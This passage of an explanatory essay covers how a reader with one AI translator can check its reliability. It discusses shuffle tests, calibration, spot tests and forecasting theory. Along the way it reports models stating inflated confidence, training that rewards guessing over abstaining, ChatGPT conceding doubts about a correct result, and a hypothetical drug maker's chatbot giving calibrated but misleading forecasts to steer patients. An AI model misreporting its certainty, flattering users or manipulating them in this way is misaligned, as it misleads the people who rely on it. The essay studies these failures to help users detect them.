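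| Comparison | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Between translators, averaged over all texts | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Between languages, averaged over all translators | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Between single translations | 0.54 | not reported |

The test ranks translators very well but is much weaker at judging a single translation. Some of that weakness comes from the experiment, because the English articles weren't exact translations of the originals and ten random orders give only a rough score. But the weaker result, 0.54, is the one that applies to a reader with one letter. Someone with a hundred letters could use the test to choose the best of several AI systems.

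The shuffle test has two advantages over rereading a translation to see whether it makes sense. Translating the segments separately prevents the AI from making an invented story coherent. The user also knows the original order of the segments without the AI's help, so if the translations fit that order, they must contain information from the letter.

Grading the English alone lacks these advantages. Paradise and colleagues had a model that saw no reference rate whole-article translations by GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model. More than 94% of the translations from each model scored at least 90 out of 100, and the smaller model did slightly better. When the researchers compared those highly rated translations with the English articles, many from the smaller model scored close to zero.

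The reader of the uncle's letter could run the test by having the AI translate each paragraph in a new conversation. A friend who hasn't seen the letter could then try to put the English paragraphs in order, without needing to know any Santali. Four paragraphs have 24 possible orders, so if the AI had invented all the translations, the friend would have about a 4% chance of finding the right order.

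A failure would be harder to interpret. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that keep calling "I'm here. Where are you?" A perfect translation of that conversation would score about 0.5, because the order of the calls hardly matters. A letter that passes on unrelated pieces of family news has the same problem. Translating paragraphs separately can also cause mistakes, for example when a pronoun refers to someone in an earlier paragraph.

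A bad translation can also pass. In the researchers' example, the segments begin with increasing numbers, so a translator that understood only the numbers could get a perfect score. With a letter, an AI that recognised only the greeting and the farewell would do better than chance. Reading the translation would usually reveal such a trick, but not an ordinary mistake in a text that otherwise makes sense.

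GPT-5 translated an article about a railway twice, once paragraph by paragraph and once as a whole, and the two versions appear to contradict each other. In the paragraph-by-paragraph version, a railway minister built two new roads in 1962–63 because of the Naga movement, a political movement in north-eastern India. In the whole-article version, the minister renewed the railway line in those years. The two versions also give different years, 2004 and 2005, for a later event on the line. A reader who knew no Santali could see from these contradictions that at least one version was wrong, even though the paragraph-by-paragraph version stays on the subject of the railway throughout.

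## The advisor's stated confidence

A reader who finds no contradictions in a translation can still ask the AI how sure it is of each sentence. It might give 95% for the offer of the field and 50% for the visit in May. These numbers come from the same source as the translation, so they help detect errors only if they tend to be lower for wrong sentences than for right ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

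Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with a weather forecaster, following the statistician A. P. Dawid. Of all the days to which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, 70% should turn out wet, and the same should hold for every other percentage. For an AI's answers, the condition is

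$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{stated confidence}=t)=t\quad\text{for every } t$$

AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An AI can have either discrimination or calibration without the other.

An AI that gives 900 answers, gets 720 right, and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, because 720 is 80% of 900. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its user can't tell from the stated confidence which 180 answers to doubt.

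A second AI also gets 720 answers right, but it gives a confidence of 95% for 600 answers and 50% for the other 300. If it is calibrated, 30 answers in the first group and 150 in the second are wrong. A user who doubts every 50% answer catches 150 of the 180 errors (83%) but also doubts 150 of the 720 right answers (21%).

Suppose a third AI gives the same answers as the second but says "99%" instead of "95%" and "90%" instead of "50%". It is badly overconfident, but it ranks the answers in the same order. Someone who knew to doubt anything below 99% would catch the same 150 errors, though few people would think to doubt an answer given with 90% confidence.

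| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Errors caught by doubting the lower-rated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | None |
| 95% or 50% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 83% |
| 99% or 90% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 83% |
| 99% every time | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.50 | None |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by stated confidence and each group weighted by its number of answers. For the third AI, the error is 16 points, because the gap is 4 points on two thirds of the answers and 40 points on the rest. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, so a single score can mislead. The AI that always says "80%" scores slightly better than the one that says "99%" or "90%", although only the latter gives its user a way to find errors.

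### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure the model's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this for multiple-choice questions by taking the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaling them to add up to 1.

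With open questions, the probability of a particular wording is a poor measure of confidence, because a model can split its probability among several wordings of the same answer. For short answers to trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues therefore showed the model the question and its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

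Chatbot users rarely see these probabilities and instead read a verbal statement, such as "80%" or "I'm fairly sure", which the model writes like the rest of its text. The statement need not match the underlying probabilities, and Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which verbal statements were less accurate than confidence read from inside the model.

None of these methods uses any information from outside the model, so an AI that always misreads "lend" as "sell" may also say it is 95% sure of the word.

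### Why training can distort confidence

Models are better calibrated after the first stage of training, called pretraining, than after later stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and the lower the probability it gives the actual text, the larger its penalty. Kalai and colleagues show why this favours calibration. If a model's probabilities for the statements it rates as likely were too high overall, scaling them all down would reduce the penalty, so a model whose pretraining has gone well should have little of this bias left. The argument covers only a weak form of calibration, but OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit it. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards some responses over others.

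Even a calibrated model makes errors. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but later training does little to reward that.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right, however small, therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On the nine, a model that says "I don't know" when unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses, so developers who train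 for high scores will end up with the model that guesses.

Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

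Without such penalties, asking a model not to guess can fail. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages. A model could guess at every question, add that it was only 20% sure, and lose no points, because these tests don't score stated confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another cause, training on human preferences, which rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

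### Measurements from 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions were puzzles about moving objects and others were exact calculations. Some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter in *Harry Potter*. The rest asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random and honestly said "25%" would expect a Brier score of 0.1875.

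Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had said "82.7%" on every question, it would have scored 0.143, so its score of 0.103 shows that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Some of that separation may only be between kinds of question, since the colour of a distant kiosk is obviously harder to know than the result of a calculation. The reader of the letter needs an AI that separates right sentences from wrong ones when they all look equally ordinary, which is harder.

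A test in which models had to find answers in evidence gave a less encouraging result. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers. In one of the test's two conditions, it gave 118 answers in that range. Its average confidence in them was 98.4%, but only 81% were right. It gave only five answers with lower confidence, and four of those were wrong. A user who doubted only those five would catch four errors and miss 22. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels, and was close to calibrated in one condition and mildly overconfident in the other.

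A related OpenAI model did much better at ranking, but its probability estimates were far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimate for these was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. An estimate of 50% for every problem would have earned a better Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability estimates.

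The model still tended to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to solve, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 5% of the problems that it rated between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight that it rated between 80% and 89%. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems rated at 75% or more would have found four of the nine solutions. The AUROC is a rough estimate because the model solved only nine problems. It also measures predictions made before the model attempted the problems, whereas a user with one source usually wants to know whether an answer they already have is correct.

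A refusal to answer is harder to interpret than a confidence percentage, because it need not mean that the model doesn't know. In ConfidenceBench, Anthropic's models and the Gemini 3 models almost never declined to answer and expressed doubt through lower percentages. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models declined more often, mainly on questions about words in books, and most of those refusals were about copyright.

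The effect of reasoning isn't settled either. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark in which training models to reason could make them worse at declining questions that have no answer. In their own test, GPT-5 had better Brier scores at its standard and high reasoning settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at its low one (0.141). These results are compatible, because a model that gives a low percentage when asked for its confidence may still answer the question when it isn't asked for one.

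Abstention also gives the user less information than a number does. If the AI that says "95%" or "50%" declined to answer instead of saying "50%", its user would see 600 answers, 30 of them wrong. The answers would be much more accurate overall, but the user couldn't tell which 30 were wrong.

### How people read confidence

A model's internal confidence can contain information that its words don't convey. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini to trivia questions and questions from specialist exams, then estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 or 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

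Other participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They ranged from a bare statement of about nine words to a long explanation of about 60 to 115 words. Participants believed the explanations more when the wording was surer. They also believed longer explanations more, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

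The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because knowing which answers to doubt didn't tell them what the right answers were.

An AI's hedges can improve people's answers even when they are unrelated to whether the AI is right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, four right and four wrong. In some groups, the researchers began half of the AI's answers with a hedge, regardless of whether those answers were right.

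| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The table shows the share of questions that participants answered correctly. First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. Hedges reduced overreliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI still did much better than those who saw hedged answers.

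The hedges couldn't have pointed people to the errors, so they probably worked by prompting people to check other sources. Participants could use any source they liked, and those in the group with first-person hedges reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A user with only one source can't do this, so a hedge helps them only if it points to likely errors.

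Research on human advisors suggests that people find confident advisors less credible when they can see that the confidence was misplaced. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes two experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues. In one, 48 students read a court transcript with a witness who was either certain or unsure. They found the certain witness more credible, but when the transcript also showed that the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half, they found the unsure witness more credible. In the other, 103 people judged two witnesses to a car accident and switched to favouring the less confident one after learning that both had made a mistake about something else that day. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), the paper on these experiments, concludes that people infer how well calibrated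 a witness is.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested how people respond to an advisor's confidence when they can't find out about the advisor's mistakes. Its 377 participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received an advisor's estimate, and could then revise their guesses. Each participant's advisor was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five, and either about 95% or about 30% confident.

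When participants learned after each photograph how accurate the advisor had been, they gave the lowest ratings to advisors who were confident and wrong. Without this feedback, participants moved 93% of the way from their own guess to a confident advisor's estimate and 60% of the way to an unsure advisor's. They moved about equally far whether the advisor was right or wrong.

A third group could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they were playing for. Participants with unsure advisors bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five, while those with confident advisors bought it only 0.63 times. The advisor's confidence made people less likely to use the only check that could have shown it was unjustified. Users who ask an AI about something they can't judge are like the participants who got no feedback.

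### Confidence that nobody has checked

Good calibration on a published test, like an accuracy score, may not carry over to Santali. Suppose an AI states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 translated sentences, 950 from widely spoken languages and 50 from Santali. If 874 of the 950 and 26 of the 50 are right, the total is 900, so the AI is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. But only 52% of its Santali translations are right, and a reader who can't judge Santali can't discover this from the AI's answers.

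The order of the percentages may be more reliable than their values, as it was with the mathematical problems. The reader could ask for a separate percentage for each sentence and doubt the lowest-rated ones first, without believing any of the numbers. This doesn't work if every sentence gets 95%. It also doesn't catch errors that the model learned as facts, which can rank alongside its best answers.

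Low confidence is usually more informative than high confidence. In the condition described above, GPT-5.6-sol was right on about 79% of all its answers and on 81% of those it rated at 90% confidence or more, a difference of less than three percentage points. Four of its five less confident answers were wrong. Five answers are too few to establish a rate, but if training pushes models to sound sure, low confidence deserves attention because the model reported it despite that training.

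A reader could also use Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule and ask the AI to translate only the sentences it is more than 90% sure of, with nine points off for each mistake. Repeating the request with a threshold of 50% would show which sentences the AI had left out. This works only if the model holds back when it is unsure, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. They leave open whether existing models do this.

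The reader of the uncle's letter can use the AI's low confidence figures to decide which sentences to ask about first if a Santali speaker ever turns up. Sentences with high figures still need checking. Even if the AI gives 98% to the sentence about the field, the reader should ask the uncle whether he is selling the field before sending any money.

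## Spot tests and later outcomes

The reader of the Santali letter could interpret the AI's percentages better if they had seen how often its earlier answers were right. A user can build a track record for the AI, perhaps the best evidence on Goldman's list, without a second expert. They can run a spot test by asking questions whose answers they already know, or wait until events show whether an answer was right. Both methods use information that doesn't come from the AI.

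### What twenty right answers show

Suppose the reader also has an older letter from the uncle, which an aunt translated by hand before she died. Her translation never went online, so the AI can't have learned it. The reader gives the AI twenty sentences from the old letter, and all twenty translations agree with the aunt's.

The AI may still make mistakes. If it gets a share *e* of such sentences wrong, its chance of translating twenty in a row correctly is (1 − *e*)²⁰. At an error rate of 5%, that chance is 36%, so a perfect score is no surprise. Statisticians therefore look for the highest error rate at which a perfect score would still have a 5% chance:

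$$(1-e)^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad e=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

The reader can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same answer, 15%, without a calculator. The table shows the limit for tests of other lengths, and how much one mistake raises it.

| Questions | Highest plausible error rate, none wrong | Highest plausible error rate, one wrong |
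|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

A short test is good at exposing a bad source. An AI that got 20% of sentences wrong would have only a 1% chance of a perfect score on 20 sentences. A perfect score is about 31 times as likely with an error rate of 5% as with one of 20%, but only 2.3 times as likely with an error rate of 1% as with one of 5%. To show that an AI errs less than once in a hundred sentences, the reader would need to test it on about 300 sentences with known translations and find no mistakes.

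These figures hold only if each sentence is an independent test. Sentences from one letter share a writer, a subject and much of their vocabulary, so an AI that gets one right is more likely to get the next one right. The formula for correlated judges also applies here. If the correlation between sentences is just 0.1, twenty sentences give about as much information as seven independent ones, and the limit rises from 14% to roughly 35%. Taking each of the twenty sentences from a different letter would be a better test.

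The questions also have to be hard enough. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* recommends giving a test to novices as well as experts, because everyone does well on a test that is too easy and badly on one that is too hard. The reader could give the same twenty sentences to an old, weak chatbot. If it also translated them all correctly, the sentences were probably too easy to show much about the newer AI.

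### From known questions to unknown ones

The 14% limit applies only to questions like those in the test, and the questions a user can check may differ in important ways from those the user can't. According to Magnus, people normally ignore this problem because it would be a strange coincidence if a source that is right about everything they can check became unreliable exactly where their own knowledge ends.

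People tend to know about things that many others have written about, and language models do best on the same things, so a reader's spot test may consist of questions the model is likely to get right. A reader who has never studied Santali may know how many people speak it and what its script is called, because these facts appear in encyclopedias. Suppose an AI gets 2% of such questions wrong, and 40% of questions about rare Santali verbs. It has a 67% chance of answering twenty of the encyclopedia questions perfectly, and would still mistranslate about two in five of the rare verbs.

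In 2023, Magnus found that ChatGPT could give a fairly good description of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. Its answers about a related idea, the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", were often terrible. Philosophers have written a great deal about inductive risk, but only a handful of papers use the thesis's name. Someone who knew about inductive risk and used it as a spot test would have trusted the chatbot on the thesis too.

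The spot test also helped cause the error. When Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT said it had no information about it. It wrote several paragraphs on the thesis only after a question about inductive risk. A chatbot that can search the web would probably do better today. But earlier messages still influence later answers, so users should keep spot tests and real questions in separate conversations.

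More recent evidence suggests that ability can still vary within a single task. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) wrote up results from an organic chemistry experiment as a student might and gave them to the free version of ChatGPT, with a different planted error in each of five conversations. When first asked to evaluate the results, ChatGPT detected a yield above 100%, a melting point about 18 degrees too low and a misread infrared spectrum. It missed a shortage of hydrogen peroxide and a starting quantity of another chemical given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. A user who had tested it on the melting point might well have trusted it to detect a quantity a thousand times too large.

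Each of those results comes from one conversation, so another run might have gone differently, but they show why a test on one kind of error is a weak guide to another. The same is true in translation. Good results on Santali in another script would be poor evidence about a letter in Ol Chiki, where Singh and Kumar found general-purpose models especially weak. The aunt's translation is a much better test because the letters share a language, a script and a writer, but it doesn't test words that appear only in the new letter.

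### Waiting for the answer

Goldman's eclipse forecast illustrates the second kind of track record, because anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day. If a person repeatedly makes statements that others can't judge at the time but that later turn out to be true, a novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is.

A source is unlikely to pass a series of checks by luck. A person who guesses ten yes-or-no questions has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them all right, and Goldman points out that many questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, so one that works was probably not picked at random. Many patients recover without treatment, however, so the novice needs to compare the outcome with untreated cases. For this reason, Goldman's example of a repair requires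 the system to recover faster than untreated ones do.

The same comparison applies to the uncle's promise to visit in May. Suppose the reader thinks the AI's translation of the promise is 80% likely to be right. If it is right, the uncle has a 90% chance of coming in May, and if it is wrong, he has a 10% chance of coming anyway. His arrival would raise the 80% to 97%, and his absence would lower it to 31%. If he visits almost every May, his arrival is very weak evidence. In either case, the reader learns mostly about this one sentence and only a little about the sentence that offers the field.

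How soon such feedback arrives depends on the subject. A repair usually succeeds or fails within days, while a letter about a planned visit takes months to test. Weather forecasters get feedback within a day or so, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes them as particularly well calibrated. The paper links overconfidence to how often people get feedback on their predictions and what kind they get.

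In science, later outcomes can take years to arrive, and experts can be badly wrong in the meantime. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* collected experts' forecasts for five attempts to repeat earlier cancer studies. All five attempts failed. Only 20% of the forecasts about statistical significance pointed in the right direction, excluding forecasts of exactly 50%. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.55, while forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

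Political and economic forecasts can take even longer to check. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave an average probability of 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. If someone started testing an AI on ten-year forecasts today, the results would arrive long after its developer had replaced it.

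Some questions never produce an outcome that the user can see. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) explains that judging a source by outcomes requires events that recur and that someone can observe. The question of whether Lee Harvey Oswald murdered Kennedy concerns a single past event, and a jury may hear a witness speak about only one case. It could be equally impossible to settle what an uncle who has died meant in a letter.

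Following advice can also make it impossible to check. If the AI translates a sentence as a warning that the village well is unsafe, the family will probably stop drinking from it, and nobody will find out whether the water would have made them ill. A user who records only the outcomes they happen to see may end up with a record almost entirely of advice that was safe to ignore.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

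Many forecasts are probabilities, which are harder to test than definite answers. If an AI gives a 70% chance of rain and the day is dry, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. A user can collect many forecasts and check their calibration, but *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test.

Their forecaster announces a chance of rain each day, then sees whether it rained. For each forecast *p*, let *n*(*p*) be the number of days on which the forecaster announced it and *r*(*p*) the share of those days on which it rained. After *t* days, the calibration score is

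$$C_t=\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{t}\,\bigl(r(p)-p\bigr)^2$$

A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring the score as close to 0 as desired, whatever the weather does.

The proof treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster tries to get a low score and an opponent, called Nature, tries to make the score high. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, for example that rain follows a dry day 60% of the time, the forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest 10% or 1%, and be nearly calibrated. This works for every strategy Nature might announce. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, the forecaster therefore has a single randomised strategy that works about as well against all of them, even when Nature announces nothing.

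The result requires the forecaster to randomise. If an adversary who controlled the weather could predict the forecast, they could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%, and every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that, for the same reason, nobody may choose the outcome after seeing that day's forecast. The forecaster also needs many days and must learn each outcome before making the next forecast.

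The theorem shows that a user can't infer knowledge from good calibration alone, even if no chatbot follows this strategy. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who says "50%" every day is perfectly calibrated, like the AI that always stated 80% confidence.

A forecaster can also pass a calibration test while hiding some of what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities and profits from what the listener does. Suppose a drug works for 90% of one kind of patient and 30% of another, the two kinds are equally common, and the manufacturer's chatbot can tell them apart. Patients will take the drug only if they think its chance of working is at least 60%. If the chatbot tells everyone "60%", it is perfectly calibrated, because the drug works for 60% of patients overall. Every patient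 then takes the drug, including those for whom an honest forecast would have been 30%. The chatbot can pass the test by averaging true forecasts like this, but it would fail if it told everyone "70%".

Better tests don't fully solve the problem. Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that meets two conditions, which Foster and Vohra set out in their 2011 survey. The test must give a result after a fixed number of forecasts, and it must be very likely to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, whatever those are. The second condition is demanding. In a one-day test, for example, a forecaster who said "50%" might have given the true probability whether or not it rained, so the test must almost always pass them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random choice among known ones.

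The reader's spot test is still useful despite the theorem, because someone who knows no Santali can't translate twenty sentences correctly by hedging. A test that demands definite answers would violate Sandroni's second condition by failing an honest expert on a question whose answer is a matter of chance, but the meaning of a sentence rarely is. Prior knowledge of the subject also helps in testing probability forecasts. The economist Colin Stewart showed that testing a single forecaster is generally possible if the tester has beliefs about how the events arise and accepts a small chance, according to those beliefs, of failing a true expert.

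### Comparing two forecasters

Testing is easier when two forecasters predict the same events. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, to any desired precision, within a fixed number of periods. The test compares the probabilities the two experts assigned to the events that occurred, and it requires no prior knowledge of the true probabilities.

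Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the rest. An informed forecaster announces these chances, while an uninformed one says "50%" every day. Both are calibrated, so a calibration test can't separate them. But on a typical set of thirty days, the informed forecaster will have given 80% to what happened on 24 days and 20% to what happened on six. The uninformed forecaster will have given it 50% every time. The ratio between the probabilities that they gave to the whole sequence is

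$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{24}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{6}\approx 325$$

After a month, the record favours the informed forecaster by about 325 to 1.

A test that compares two experts works only if one of them is informed. *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) summarises the result: either the test picks out the informed expert, or the other expert's forecasts were close to the informed ones anyway. The guarantee disappears if neither expert knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that ignorant forecasters can pass a test meant to select only forecasters who know the truth, even without coordinating. Two chatbots that learned the same mistakes could both be uninformed, so the one with the better record could still be wrong.

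A user with one AI can apply part of this idea by becoming the second forecaster. Kavaler and Smorodinsky ask what a tester should do after rejecting the only expert, and suggest that she would probably fall back on another expert or her own intuition. The user can write down their own probability that the uncle will visit in May before asking the AI, and do the same for later letters. If the AI consistently gives higher probabilities than the user to what actually happens, the user has a reason to prefer its forecasts, though the comparison shows only which of the two did better.

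### Judging a source by whether it agrees

When no outcome is available, people often judge a source by whether its statements sound right to them. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes Bovens and Hartmann's model of this. In the model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. The listener doesn't know which, so each report changes both their belief about the claim and their trust in the source.

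If *h* is the listener's probability for a claim and *r* the probability that the source is reliable, then after the source asserts the claim, that second probability becomes

$$\frac{rh}{rh+\frac{1}{2}(1-r)}$$

This is lower than *r* whenever *h* is below one half, so surprising claims always reduce trust.

Suppose the reader is 90% sure that the uncle would never sell his field and thinks the AI is 80% likely to be reliable. The letter does offer the field for sale. The table shows what happens if the AI reports this correctly and if it wrongly confirms the reader's belief.

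| The AI's answer | Trust in the AI afterwards | Reader's probability of a sale | Trust once the uncle confirms the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field is for sale (right) | 44% | 50% | 89% |
| The field is not for sale (wrong) | 88% | 1% | 0% |

Before the uncle speaks, the AI that corrected the reader has lost almost half its credibility, and the AI that repeated the mistake has gained some. If the correct AI then contradicts another false belief that the reader holds with 90% confidence, the reader's trust in it falls to 14%. This second correction raises the reader's probability of the truth from 10% to only 22%, compared with 50% the first time. Once an outcome is available, the reader trusts the correct AI more than the one that repeated the mistake.

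Checking an AI against the reader's confident beliefs adds no information beyond what the reader already believed. It penalises the AI when the reader is wrong and needs the correction. It also rewards sycophancy, because an AI that sides with the user will seem more reliable than an honest one. The reader has still applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout, since a source that contradicted these beliefs would usually be wrong if nine in ten of them were true.

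People behave somewhat like this. Collins and colleagues had participants read claims from sources such as a clinical nurse specialist. Some read that drinking plenty is a good remedy for a severe cough, and others read that Valium is. Unexpected claims lowered people's trust in the source. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also supported Bovens and Hartmann's model. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) found that people underuse helpful advice partly because they are very confident in their own first answer. They discounted advice less on difficult tasks, where they were less confident.

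In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to compare ways of estimating the quality of evidence, and found conditions in which no strategy helps. In their 2024 paper, they report that adjusting trust based on agreement made surprisingly little difference to accuracy, compared with assuming that every source is right 66% of the time. This was true whether the evidence was actually right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time.

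Adjusting trust made the simulated people more likely to end up at opposite extremes. Among those who received evidence but never talked to each other, this happened only if they adjusted their trust. A few misleading early reports can convince someone of a falsehood, and accurate reports then make the source look unreliable. Two users of the same AI could reach opposite conclusions about its reliability this way, without either of them checking an answer.

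### Known good and known bad

A user can test the AI on cases where the right answer is already known. Lavinda's protocol uses pairs of cases, one known to be good and the other identical except for one planted error. The good case is essential because an AI that flags everything will catch every planted error. The user needs both the hit rate, which is the share of bad cases the AI flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good cases it flags.

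In the chemistry test, each case had its own conversation with three requests. Lavinda first asked for a routine evaluation, then said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT caught three of the five planted errors at the first request and all five at the second.

The second request also produced doubts about the good case. In all six conversations, ChatGPT began its reply by conceding that the assistant might be right. It kept its correct calculation for the good case, but by the third request it called the melting point "almost too good". Even after ChatGPT recognised that 2.75 litres should have been millilitres, it still gave the yield as 51.2% instead of about 55.5%.

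This was a demonstration with one run per case, for a total of six conversations and 18 responses. Lavinda scored the responses alone, knowing which cases contained errors, and couldn't identify the model behind the website. Even if the five errors were a random sample, catching three would be consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the protocol is more useful than the results.

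The reader could adapt it to the aunt's translation as follows:

1. Choose forty sentences from the old letter that resemble the ones that matter in the new one, with similar verbs, amounts and dates.
2. Leave twenty of the aunt's translations as they are, and change one detail in each of the others, such as "sell" to "rent".
3. Show the AI each Santali sentence with its English version in a new conversation, and ask in the same neutral words whether the translation is accurate.
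4. Count the changed translations that it flags and the unchanged ones that it flags by mistake.

If the AI flags twelve of the twenty changed translations and one of the unchanged ones, its objections are worth taking seriously, but its approval is weak evidence that a translation is correct. A user needs both rates to interpret an AI's check of its own work. With only twenty changed translations, the true share of changes the AI catches could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

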